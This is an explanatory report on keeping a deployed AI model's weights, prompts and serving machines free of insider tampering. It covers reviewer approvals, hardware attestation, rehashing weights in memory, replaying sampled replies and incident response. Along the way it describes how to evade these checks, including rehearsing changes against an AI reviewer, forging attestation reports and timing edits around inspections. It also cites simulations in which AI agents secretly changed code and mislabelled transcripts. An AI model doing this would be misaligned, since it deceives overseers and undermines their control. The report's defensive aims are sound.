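Google relies mostly on teammates to review bypasses afterward, and they might go through the past week's at a regular meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to notice when a colleague keeps opening something the job doesn't require. A central group looks for patterns across teams, such as an intruder moving from one to the next. Barrett and colleagues caution that without a culture that takes these reviews seriously, reviewers approve bypasses without scrutiny and people come to use them routinely. Teammates may also be reluctant to accuse a friend, so the central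 group should also review any bypass that involved a model.

### Too many requests

AI tools let engineers write code faster, so approvers may have many more changes to review. A company could check whether reviews are getting worse by tracking the share of changes it later reverses. A steady share would suggest that reviewers still catch ordinary mistakes, but it would be weak evidence that they catch sabotage, because people reverse a change only after they notice something wrong with it.

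An approver with five hours a week for reviews can spend 30 minutes on each of ten requests, but only 15 minutes on each of twenty. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that enters Anthropic's production codebases. If the engineer who submits such code has only skimmed it, the approver may be the first human to read it closely, even though two people formally agree to the change.

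The most effective remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. Google does this by replacing open-ended access with small tools that each do one well-defined task, so that people need to approve only the unusual commands. If the imaginary company releases new weights once a month, its approvers have twelve such decisions a year and can spend a day on each. Prompts change more often but are short. Both kinds of change should have their own queue, so that they don't arrive in the middle of fifty routine code changes.

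### Whether an AI reviewer counts as a second person

With so much to review, companies will be tempted to let an AI model act as the second person. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files and for small updates to changes a reviewer has already approved. In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic also planned to keep central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027 and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. Anthropic describes these uses as adding to human scrutiny, and its rule for access to weights still requires a second employee.

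There are good reasons to keep requiring human approval. An AI reviewer isn't independent of the people who run it, because anyone who can edit its system prompt or replace its weights can control what it approves. At an AI company, that could be the same engineer who wants the change. An insider can also test versions of a change on a copy of the reviewer. If the reviewer passed 30% of bad changes and the insider tried five versions different enough for the results to be independent, there would be an 83% chance that at least one passed. Nobody else would know about the failed attempts, whereas a human approver would probably remember the first one.

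Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers can also write inputs designed to mislead an AI that reviews code. The reviewer might also misbehave without being attacked. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading AI models, working as agents, secretly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Because these were simulations, they don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary work. They are still a reason not to let one copy of a model approve a change written by another, since both copies may have the same fault.

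An AI reviewer is much safer with the power to block a change than with the power to approve one. Under the earlier assumptions, one random human approver passes the bad change 31% of the time. If an AI that misses 30% of bad changes also had to approve, and its mistakes were unrelated to the human's, the figure would fall to 9%. An insider who rehearsed would have a better chance than that, but no higher than 31% as long as the human kept reading as carefully as before. If the human approvers began to trust the AI and passed everything it passed, the chance would rise to 30%, or higher for an insider who had rehearsed.

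An AI veto is likely to be most useful for prompts and code. Weights are harder for an AI to judge, since even the leading models Zeng and colleagues tried did not reliably spot a planted backdoor.

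## Using hardware to prove which weights are loaded

Signatures, log proofs and approvals protect the imaginary company only if its 200 machines really run the loading program that enforces them. An administrator could install a different program that loads any file and reports that every check passed. Remote attestation makes this much harder to hide. It is a hardware-signed statement that shows a remote party which software a machine has loaded. It usually leaves out the weights unless somebody deliberately adds them.

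### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Attestation starts in the factory. The chip maker puts a secret key in each processor, where ordinary software can't read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The rest happens each time a machine starts:

1. The first code to run, which is fixed in the hardware, hashes the next program before starting it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on through the firmware (built-in software that controls the hardware), the operating system and the serving program.
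2. The processor adds each hash, called a measurement, to a protected register.
3. A verifier, which is a program on another machine, sends a fresh random number.
4. The processor signs the register's value together with the random number. The result is the report.
5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with its policy, a list of approved values.
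6. If everything matches, the verifier releases something the machine needs, such as the key that decrypts the weights or the customers' requests.

The register works like the hash chain described earlier for logs. Software can't set its value directly and can only extend it:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(next program))

If an administrator replaces the graphics driver with a false one, the genuine program that starts the driver hashes it first, so the register already holds the wrong value when the false driver begins to run. The false driver can add more hashes, but it can't feasibly find any that bring the register back to the approved value.

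The random number prevents replay. Without it, the administrator could save a good report on Monday, install different software on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's report. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the basic report as

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

where the nonce is the verifier's random number and the signing key never leaves the hardware.

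A fresh report can still come from the wrong machine, because an altered machine could pass the random number to an unaltered one and forward the report it gets back. To prevent this, the approved software creates a new key pair when it starts and includes the public key in the report. The verifier then encrypts everything it sends with that key, so the altered machine can't read it.

### Why a standard report leaves out the weights

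Start-up measurements cover programs, and weights are data that the serving program reads from disk afterwards. Two machines running the same software therefore produce identical measurements even if one loads the approved model and the other loads a backdoored one. If a company advertises that its models run on attested hardware, a customer still has to ask whether the attestation report identifies the model.

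The company can cover the weights in the attestation report in several ways. The simplest is to write the hash of the approved weights into the serving program's settings, measure those settings at start-up and have the program refuse any weights that don't match. A report on the software then also identifies the weights, but the verifier's policy has to change with every release.

Alternatively, the program can hash the weights as it loads them and put the result in the report. Reports from Intel's and AMD's server processors have a 64-byte field for data that the software supplies, which holds a 32-byte hash of the model and a 32-byte random number. If the report must also include a public key, the program can hash all three together.

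A program can also check a large file piece by piece. The company puts the root of a Merkle tree in the measured settings, and the program checks each block against that root every time it reads the block. This avoids a long wait at start-up because the machine doesn't have to hash the whole file first.

Whichever way the company chooses, the verifier depends on the program that does the hashing. A malicious program could hash the 400 approved files and then load different ones. The verifier must therefore check the program's measurement as well as the weights' hash, and someone must have reviewed the program's code. As with signatures, the hash has to cover the 4-bit copy and any adapters in use.

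### A working prototype and what it costs

Duddu and He published one of the most complete examples in September 2026. They wanted people who don't trust one another or the server's operator to be able to ask a language model questions about private data. Each participant needs evidence that only the agreed model handled the data.

The server has an Intel processor with a trusted execution environment called TDX, and one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, running in confidential-computing mode. When the system starts, a script inside the protected environment hashes the weights, including an adapter that makes the model less likely to leak private data. The hardware signs the hash together with a random number from the verifier. The verifier checks the signatures using certificates and services from Intel and NVIDIA, and compares the hash with the expected one.

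The system can also produce a signed record for each answer, covering the system prompt, the inputs, the output and the earlier statement about the model. A changed prompt gives a different hash, so users could check that a published prompt, such as Grok's, was the one in use. Someone who wants to keep a prompt secret can publish only its hash in advance.

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Hashing the weights of Ministral-8B, once | 58.4 seconds |
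| Hashing the weights of OLMo-2-7B, once | 59.1 seconds |
| Hashing the weights of gemma-2-9b, once | 65.1 seconds |
| Hashing and signing for each computation, with a new hardware report each time | 0.02% to 0.18% of running time |
| The same, with a key that the hardware has certified once | 0.001% to 0.014% of running time |

The method in the last row is faster because it avoids repeated requests for hardware reports, which are slow. The software creates a signing key in protected memory, has the hardware sign a statement about that key, and uses the key for everything afterwards. Duddu and He also put the results for several participants in a Merkle tree, so that one hardware report covers them all.

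These percentages look small partly because the prototype is slow. In one application, a single answer took more than ten seconds, mostly because a second model checked it for leaks. In another, hashing and hardware signing took roughly 6 to 11 milliseconds per participant. If a chatbot replied in half a second, 10 milliseconds would be 2% of that time, and the certified key would reduce that share to about 0.1%. Running a model inside a trusted execution environment adds its own overhead, which Duddu and He put at less than 7% based on earlier benchmarks.

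Hashing would need to be faster for a large model. If the three models used 2 bytes per weight, the script processed about a quarter of a gigabyte per second. At that speed, the imaginary company's half-terabyte copy would take 33 minutes to hash and the 2-terabyte original over two hours. The prototype computes a single ordinary SHA-256 hash, so a Merkle tree like Gan and Ghodsi's would speed it up.

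Duddu and He used models that fit on one GPU. They expect larger models to be straightforward, but a large model needs more evidence. The half-terabyte copy would fill at least six GPUs like theirs. If each of the 200 machines had eight GPUs and one CPU, and each chip produced its own report, the verifier would have to check 1,800 reports and confirm that each group of nine came from the same machine.

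The random number in the report proves that the signature is new, but the signed hash may be old. If a machine hashes its weights on Monday and signs a report on Friday, the report shows what it loaded on Monday. Detecting a later change in memory requires a separate check.

### Withholding the key or withholding the traffic

A company can store its checkpoint in encrypted form and have a verifier release the decryption key only to machines whose attestation reports prove that they run approved software. In September 2026, OPAQUE proposed the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the public demonstration used synthetic evidence, not reports from real chips.

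Withholding the decryption key is a good defence against theft, since a stolen copy is useless without it. It does much less against a model swap, because a saboteur can use unencrypted replacement weights that don't need the key.

To prevent a swap, the router should send customers' requests only to machines whose reports contain the approved hash of the weights, and should encrypt each request with the key from that machine's report. The saboteur's unapproved 201st machine would then receive nothing it could read. In case the saboteur also controls the router, the customer's own device can check the report instead, as long as it gets the list of approved values from somewhere the saboteur can't change.

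### What NVIDIA's current chips leave to the CPU

NVIDIA offers confidential computing on its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and on the newer Blackwell generation. In this mode, the GPU works with a CPU-based trusted execution environment that protects the driver and the serving program. Both chips can sign attestation reports. Major cloud providers rent such machines, so a company doesn't have to build its own.

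The SL5 draft identifies two limits. Thiergart and colleagues explain that on Blackwell, isolating the GPU's memory and checking its code both depend on the CPU's trusted execution environment, so someone who breaks the CPU's protection may also be able to get past the GPU's. Commercial vendors also leave physical attacks out of their threat models, so they don't promise to stop someone who can open the machine.

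Both limits matter for insiders. An administrator may control much of the software on the CPU, and a data-centre technician can touch the hardware.

### What SL5 asks of AI chips

Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator (a GPU or similar AI chip) to protect itself even if the rest of the machine, called the host, is compromised. Their main requirements are:

| Requirement | What it should prevent |
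|---|---|
| An identity key in dedicated secure hardware that the host can't reach | Someone copying the key and forging reports |
| Memory isolation under the accelerator's own control | A compromised host reading or changing the weights |
| Firmware signed by the manufacturer and checked at start-up | Someone replacing the code that enforces the other protections |
| Signature checks on all other code before it runs | The host running unapproved code on the accelerator |
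| Encrypted links between accelerators | Someone reading or altering data as it passes between chips |
| Tamper protection for the computing cores and memory | Physical attacks on data that is unencrypted during calculation |

The accelerator would have to block the host's access before decrypting anything, and encrypt its data again before restoring that access. Accelerators that work together would check one another's identities without relying on the host.

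Even if every piece of code is signed, an attacker might combine approved operations in a harmful order. Thiergart and colleagues worry mainly that this could leak the weights, but a similar attack might alter them. They describe two possible solutions. Firmware could accept operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the need to trust the CPU. Or the company could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these are safe in any combination. The second option doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it may make the company's software more complex.

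A company can't add most of these features to chips it already owns. Designers have to include them before the chip goes into production, so buyers must ask for them years in advance. The draft's goal is to make its highest level of protection possible by 2028 or 2029, but it lists the availability of suitable accelerators by then as an open question. When the chips arrive, the buyer should test a sample to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that the reports are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

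The draft's attestation requirement covers an accelerator's identity, configuration and firmware, but doesn't explicitly include a hash of the weights, so a company could probably meet it without proving which model it serves. Anyone who adopts the standard to prevent sabotage should add that hash to their own requirements.

### Services that let outsiders check what is running

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which has a public log of its server software, is the best-known service that outsiders can check. When Apple announced it in June 2024, it promised to publish the operating system, the applications and all relevant executables for inspection. Weights are not executables, so users can't tell from that promise alone which model answers them. They would also need to know whether the public log includes the model's hash.

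Meta announced a similar service for WhatsApp, Private Processing, in April 2025, and Google followed with Private AI Compute in November. Both companies presented their services mainly as a way to use AI in the cloud without exposing personal data to the company. A service could keep that promise even if somebody had replaced its model with a backdoored one.

This emphasis on secrecy is common in the field. A white paper from Anthropic defines confidential inference as running a model while keeping the user's data, the model's weights and architecture, or both confidential. The hardware used for this can also help with integrity, but only if the operator includes the weights in what the hardware measures.

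Tinfoil, a startup that serves openly downloadable models on such hardware, does include the weights. It packs them into a read-only disk image and puts the root of the image's Merkle tree in the settings that the hardware measures. Anyone can download the same weights and compute the root independently. With a secret model, customers could still compare the hardware's reports with a published hash to confirm that every machine they reached had loaded the same release, but someone with access to the weights would have to confirm that this release was the model that inspectors had tested.

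### Forged reports from real hardware

Attestation depends on keeping the chip's signing key secret. In October 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the trusted execution environments of server processors. Each attack required attaching equipment to a server's memory. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for each of the other two. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail worked on DDR5, which current servers use.

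WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can produce a valid report for software that isn't running. TEE.fail also used forged CPU reports to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, which illustrates the dependence that the SL5 draft later criticised. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

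If a verifier accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker might not need to enter the company's data centre. The attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use that key to sign reports for a machine somewhere else. The imaginary company should therefore keep a list of the chips in its own 200 machines and reject reports from all others. The attacker would then have to tamper with one of those machines, which locks, cameras and a second person in the room can help prevent. Customers who rent machines from a cloud provider would need the provider to confirm which chips are in its buildings.

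Side-channel attacks can also extract secrets from indirect signs, such as how long a calculation takes. Duddu and He hid one such sign by making every answer take the same number of steps, but they excluded attacks on the trusted execution environment itself. They also assumed that the chip makers were trustworthy. A dishonest chip maker, or an intruder with its certificate keys, could issue a valid certificate for a fake chip, which the verifier could not distinguish from a real one.

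### Tampering through firmware and drivers

Attackers can sometimes reach the weights without physical access to the machine or forging an attestation report. In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium showed how someone could alter a model through the software and firmware it runs on. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the demonstration as a partnership with NVIDIA.

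何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that the researchers remotely changed one model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In another test, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said such an attack takes less than a minute, gives users no sign that anything is wrong and could work on other makers' hardware.

The minute doesn't include the time needed to gain access to the machine. The report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) attributes the danger to "a sufficiently privileged component", so the attacker must first control software or firmware with extensive access to the machine. This is hard for an outsider, but some administrators have this access as part of their job. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*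 (Geller, 2026) identifies the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target.

NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block them. If NVIDIA is right, the demonstration is a good reason to turn those protections on and does not show that they fail. Eclypsium sells firmware security, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but two independent hardware experts endorsed its findings.

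A baseboard management controller is a small processor that lets administrators reconfigure a server and update its firmware remotely, even when the server is switched off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the firmware of such controllers and built nine working exploits. Cybersecurity News describes a flaw, disclosed in March 2025, that let remote attackers bypass the login on some controllers. That June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers were known to be using.

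Attestation can help here if the measurements include the controller's firmware. A verifier that checks only the CPU and GPUs may approve a machine even if an attacker has taken over its controller. The imaginary company should ask its suppliers which components the attestation reports cover, and find another way to check the rest.

The policy also needs regular updates, because old firmware can be genuine and correctly signed but still unsafe. When a supplier announces a serious flaw, the company should remove the affected version from the approved list. If all 200 machines run that version, removing it at once would take the whole service offline, so the company would need to update the machines in groups and set a date after which the verifier rejects any machine still running the old version.

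## Rechecking a running model and responding to a mismatch

An attestation report describes what a machine loaded, perhaps weeks ago. Duddu and He's prototype, for example, hashes the weights at start-up and reuses that hash for every later answer. A company that wants to know what its 200 machines are running today has to recheck them while they operate, and it should decide in advance what to do when a check fails.

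### What can change after loading

*Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, October 2026) demonstrated how a malicious software library could edit a small language model in GPU memory. After the edit, the model gave a very different answer to the same question, although the checkpoint on disk had not changed. The edit consisted of ordinary GPU calculations, so there was nothing for security tools that watch for suspicious files or network traffic to detect. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells GPU monitoring software, and they used a toy model. But the editing method, which makes a small correction to one weight matrix, has been public since 2022.

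Stored values can also change without anyone writing to them. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first such attack on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory. The attack cut the accuracy of models by up to 80%. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use a different type of memory, so the result may not apply to them.

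Faults can affect working data as well as weights. A server often keeps intermediate results for text that many requests share, such as a system prompt. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) found that the damage from a corrupted block keeps growing because the server never checks the block before reusing it. The paper proposes hashing each block when the server stores it and again at every reuse. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it.

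An insider can also add an adapter or reroute requests without changing the weights. These changes don't require a restart, so they wouldn't trigger a check at loading.

The company has three ways to look for such changes:

| Check | What it detects | Main cost | False alarms from harmless numerical differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehash the weights in memory | Any changed weight on that machine | Probably seconds of GPU time | Practically none |
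| Replay sampled requests on a trusted copy | Replies the approved model would not have given | A separate machine, and stored prompts and replies | Very frequent without a tolerance for small differences |
| Test the outputs from outside | A different model, or a change in how it responds | Cents to a few dollars | Up to about 7% in two recent tests |

### Rehashing the weights in memory

Weights stay fixed while a model serves requests, so rounding differences in its calculations don't affect their hash. However, the serving program may rearrange the weights as it loads them, so their hashes in memory may not match the hashes of the files. The company should therefore take its reference hashes from a trusted machine with the same setup, after the weights have loaded.

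The check is probably fast. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that GPUs could verify a terabyte-sized model in seconds, because the fastest ones read their own memory at up to 3 terabytes per second. Gan and Ghodsi's measurements imply that a GPU can hash the 8.6 gigabytes of GPT2-XL in roughly a tenth of a second. On the imaginary company's machines, each of eight GPUs would hold about 63 gigabytes of the 4-bit copy and could hash it in under a second. Even at a tenth of that speed, an hourly check would take only 0.2% of a machine's time.

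An insider could restore the correct weights before each hourly check and put the altered ones back afterwards, so the checks should come at unpredictable times. *SILK* (2026) proposes checking data continuously as it moves between memory and the processor. Checking small pieces means storing and moving many extra check values, but checking large pieces makes the processor wait longer or start calculating with data it may later have to reject. The design saves space by hiding the check values in the least significant bits of the data.

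The program that computes the hash may also be compromised. The malicious library in Stojaczyk and Tinoco's demonstration ran inside the serving program, and from there it might have been able to report the old, correct hash. Mixing a fresh random number into each hash would prevent the library from reusing an old one, but it could still hash the clean files on disk instead of the weights in memory. The hashing should therefore run in separate, attested software that reads the GPU's memory itself.

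### Replaying sampled requests

Unlike rehashing, replaying requests can detect a changed prompt or a request that went to an unapproved machine, because it starts from the reply the customer received.

A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the serving program uses random numbers to choose among the likely ones. A starting value called a seed determines those random numbers. If the company records the prompt, reply, seed and model version, a trusted machine can later work out which tokens the approved model should have chosen.

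*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a system of this kind. A server separate from the machines that run the model receives customers' requests and logs each exchange. An isolated machine replays a secret random sample, and the security team reviews large discrepancies. The sample must be secret because a saboteur who knew which requests would be replayed could answer only those honestly.

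Replaying a reply is faster than generating it, because the trusted machine can process the finished text all at once instead of one token at a time. The same work puts the speedup at 3 to 10 times. Replaying 1% of replies would therefore add roughly 0.1% to 0.3% to the company's computing, but the company would need at least one spare machine that can hold the whole model.

Requiring a recheck to reproduce each reply exactly would cause frequent false alarms. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same request, run 1,000 times with no randomness in the choice of tokens, gave 80 different replies, because rounding differences changed which token was chosen when scores were almost equal. In the paper's own tests, over 98% of tokens agreed when the seeds matched, but a long reply has many chances to differ. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*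 (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found harmless mismatches in only 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens on four models, yet 41% to 87% of complete replies contained at least one.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how large each disagreement is. The trusted machine computes

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

for each token *i*. Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, gᵢ is the random number that the seed determines, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness affects the choice. The token with the highest *z* should win. The measure of suspicion is the gap between that token's *z* and the *z* of the token the customer received.

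Suppose the trusted machine computes scores of 7.31 for "blue", 7.30 for "clear" and 4.10 for "falling". If the customer received "clear", rounding could explain the 0.01 gap from the top score. A gap of 3.21 for "falling" would be much harder to explain.

Averaging these gaps over about 300 tokens was enough to distinguish a model converted to 4 bits from the original. The method scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Subtler changes, such as storing the working data at lower precision, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

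The hardware matters too. When they accepted results from several types of GPU as normal for Qwen3-30B-A3B, their standard score could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The score could detect the difference again when the trusted machine matched the serving machine. The imaginary company should therefore replay requests on the same type of GPU, with the same software and the same 4-bit copy.

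### Adding up weak evidence without constant false alarms

If a company runs a test with a 1% false-alarm rate once a day, it should expect three or four false alarms a year, and more if it tests each machine separately. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues avoid this by keeping a running score that the company can check after every reply.

They first measure how often honest replies contain a mismatch above a given size. The score starts at 1. Each new reply multiplies it by

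1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if not, q is the highest plausible rate for honest replies, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. With q = 0.1 and λ = 2, a suspicious reply multiplies the score by 2.8 and any other reply multiplies it by 0.8. On an honest machine, the average factor is at most

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. A score like this has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring continues. If an alteration made half the replies suspicious, the score would typically reach 200 after about 13 replies.

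The actual method averages seven such scores for mismatches of different sizes and adjusts λ as it goes. With the alarm at 200, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, including 0.5% for a mistake in estimating q. That limit holds only while the prompts, model and serving software resemble those used for calibration. After a software update, the company may have to measure q again.

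In the test attack, a compromised server stole the model's weights by hiding pieces of them in its choice of words. When the attacker didn't know the seeds, the method raised the alarm in all 1,000 simulated runs for every model, after a median of 6 to 14 replies, and it raised no false alarms in the honest runs. An older rule, which treated a single sufficiently unlikely token as dangerous, missed this attack and raised false alarms in every honest run.

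An attacker who knew the seeds could exploit near-ties to avoid detection, and the new method then missed some attacks completely. Seeds should therefore stay as secret as possible from the people who run the serving machines.

These error rates don't apply directly to sabotage, because neither team tested deliberately altered weights. A badly damaged model would probably be easy to catch. But a backdoor like the one Zeng and colleagues planted barely affects ordinary replies, so replay would reveal little unless a replayed request contained the trigger. If the company replays 1% of requests and an attacker uses the trigger five times, there is only a 4.9% chance that the sample includes any of those five requests.

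### Testing the outputs from outside

Outside tests need only the replies that any customer can get, so customers can run them without permission. They are weaker than replay, but the company's staff can also use them to check the whole route from request to reply.

*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services, covers methods for verifying a model's outputs but identifies only one that a customer can run alone. This test compares the service's replies with those from a known copy of the model. Using an average of ten samples per prompt, it detected a range of changes with a median success rate of 77.4%. If the weights are secret, the customer has no known copy and can only compare the service's current replies with its past ones.

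In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a way to detect changes to a model through its API using few tokens. They look for short prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token. When they set the temperature to zero, the service sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model often breaks the tie, so only one of them appears from then on.

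They send each of five such prompts three times and compare the answers with 50 earlier ones per prompt. Chance alone can look like a change on one prompt, because if both tokens are equally likely, all three answers will be the same 25% of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, which is why it helps to use several.

In laboratory tests on nine models, the method scored 0.9 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, meaning that a randomly chosen changed model would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen unchanged one 90% of the time. Hourly monitoring would cost about $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The best earlier method that also used only the text of replies scored 0.61 at that price. The new method could detect even a single step of further training, with a score of 0.87.

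Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public change log confirmed a change that had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The test can't show whether anyone authorized a change, and new hardware or software can also trigger it. A company that runs the test on its own service should compare each alarm with its change log.

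A saboteur may replace only some of the replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for someone who has the claimed model's weights. The test measures how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it, adjusts for the service's unknown temperature, and counts the replies that still look very unusual. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents in service charges, it wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model wrote 10% of the replies, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. It almost never caught the substitution in one of the other three, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. This gap is serious because a saboteur's altered copy may resemble the original even more closely.

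*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tests for a model swap partway through a conversation. It wrongly flagged 2% to 7% of honest conversations at a setting meant to allow 5%. One of its scoring methods flagged every conversation in which only the temperature had changed, while the others were largely unaffected by that change. The company therefore has to decide which changes should be flagged before it chooses a test.

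### How many machines to check

If rehashing takes only seconds, the company can rehash the weights on all 200 machines every day. A more thorough inspection, in which an independent team takes a machine out of service and examines its memory, software and firmware, may have to be limited to a sample of the machines.

Suppose the team draws 20 of the 200 machines at random each day. A single altered machine has a 20/200, or 10%, chance of being in the sample. The chance that the team inspects it at least once in 30 days is

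1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%

If ten machines are altered, the chance that all 20 inspections miss them on the first day is

180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191 = 0.34

so the team finds at least one with a probability of 66%.

These figures assume that an inspection always recognises an altered machine and that the alteration lasts. If inspections recognise an altered machine only 80% of the time, the chance of catching one altered machine falls to 8% in a day and 92% over 30 days. If a saboteur alters a machine for one hour and then restores it without a trace, an inspection at a random time of day has about a 0.4% chance of catching it.

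The team could instead shuffle the list and inspect every machine once in ten days. Within ten days, that would catch any lasting alteration present when the cycle began. But an administrator whose machine passed on the first day would know that nobody would inspect it for at least the next nine days. A few extra random inspections each day would remove that certainty. In either case, someone other than the machines' administrators should draw the sample and keep it secret until the inspection begins.

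Replay needs similar planning. If the company replays 1,000 replies a day, about five will come from any one machine. At 500 tokens each, those five replies total 2,500 tokens, which is within the range Karvonen and colleagues needed to detect subtle changes. But the company has to calculate a separate result for each machine, because five bad replies may not noticeably change an average over all 1,000. It should also compare results by customer, in case someone is sending one customer's requests to a different model.

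### When a check fails

Most mismatches will probably have innocent causes, such as a faulty memory chip or an update that someone forgot to log. The first steps should be the same for every mismatch, because nobody knows the cause at that point and a careless response can destroy the evidence.

The router should stop sending requests to the machine with the mismatch, and the security team should cut its network connections except for one that the investigators control. Nobody should restart the machine, because that would reload the approved weights and erase the altered ones, along with any malicious code that existed only in memory. The team should also rehash the weights on the other 199 machines immediately.

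**Preserving the machine's memory and logs.** Two people should copy the weights from the GPUs, the serving program's memory, the list of loaded libraries and the machine's logs. Copying half a terabyte takes about seven minutes over a ten-gigabit connection. They should then hash the copies and enter the hashes in the tamper-evident log, so that nobody can replace the evidence unnoticed. If the machine uses a trusted execution environment, its operators can't normally read the protected memory, so the company needs to have an approved export method in place before an incident.

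Comparing the copied weights with the approved ones may reveal the cause of the mismatch. A single flipped bit suggests a memory fault, accidental or deliberate. Changes throughout one matrix suggest an edit like the one in Stojaczyk and Tinoco's demonstration, and changes to almost all the weights suggest a model swap or the wrong version. Stojaczyk and Tinoco's company has a monitoring tool that links each GPU calculation to the code that started it, which could help identify the library that made the change.

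If only one machine's memory shows a mismatch, the current release is probably sound and the other machines can keep serving it. If the stored files or the release itself are suspect, the company should go back to the latest version whose hash, provenance record and approvals are all valid, which may be older than the previous release. The emergency bypass can speed this up if approvers have already accepted a fallback version. The suspect machine should stay out of service because an attacker may have altered its firmware too.

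To find the affected outputs, investigators should start with everything the machine produced since its last successful check. If the service answers 10 million requests a day, each machine answers about 50,000. Hourly rehashing would leave about 2,100 replies in doubt. Random inspections alone, which reach each machine every ten days on average, could easily leave 500,000 in doubt.

Investigators can narrow this down by replaying all the replies in doubt. They can set aside those that match the trusted model's output, since Karvonen and colleagues point out that a reply is effectively legitimate if the misconfigured model produced exactly the same tokens as the trusted one. They can then examine the rest, starting with the largest discrepancies, and warn the customers who received bad replies, as well as any who let the model write code or act on their behalf. Replay works only if the company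 kept the prompts, replies and seeds, so it has to weigh the ability to investigate against customers' privacy when it decides how long to store them.

Replaying requests on the current checkpoint would not reveal tampering that happened before the release, because the trusted copy would have the same fault. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional case in which a company discovers after nine months that foreign intelligence operatives had poisoned the training of its coding model. Nobody can separate the safe code from the dangerous code, so governments and businesses rewrite years of work. Comparing the model's replies with those of an older, clean model might help investigators decide what to examine first, but two untampered versions would also differ in many places.

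**The suspected insider's team should not run the inquiry.** None of its members should collect the evidence, choose which logs to examine or decide when the case is closed. Investigators will still need to question them, because they run the altered machine and know it best. The inquiry should report to someone outside the team's management chain. If senior managers could be involved, an outside firm should lead the inquiry and report to the board.

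The investigators should compare the company's change log with the copies of its root that outside witnesses hold, to check whether someone has rewritten the log. Anyone who could have made the change should temporarily lose the ability to alter models, logs or signing keys. Restricting the whole group protects the evidence without accusing one person over a mismatch that a faulty chip may have caused. The same restriction should apply to any AI agent that had access, and the investigators shouldn't use another copy of that agent to analyse the evidence.

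## Would the safeguards stop a determined insider?

A good response plan limits the damage from a bad change, but a company also needs to know how much each insider could do before anyone noticed. Suppose the imaginary company has every safeguard described so far working: signed weights, provenance records, a log with outside witnesses, randomly drawn approvers, a split signing key, attestation that covers the weights, and unannounced rechecks. How far these constrain an insider depends on the insider's job.

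| Role | Blocked | Only recorded, or detected afterwards | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server administrator | Serving customers from a machine that has loaded unapproved weights | Changes to the weights in memory, restarts, firmware updates | Shutting machines down, and some physical attacks on the chips |
| Researcher who prepares fine-tuning data | Editing the finished checkpoint, or exchanging a dataset after the company has recorded its hash | Which datasets went into training and who supplied them | Harmful examples in a dataset that colleagues approved |
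| Release engineer | Releasing a checkpoint alone, or one with gaps in its history | The choice of checkpoint, the test results and the stated reason | Proposing a flawed checkpoint that passes the usual tests |
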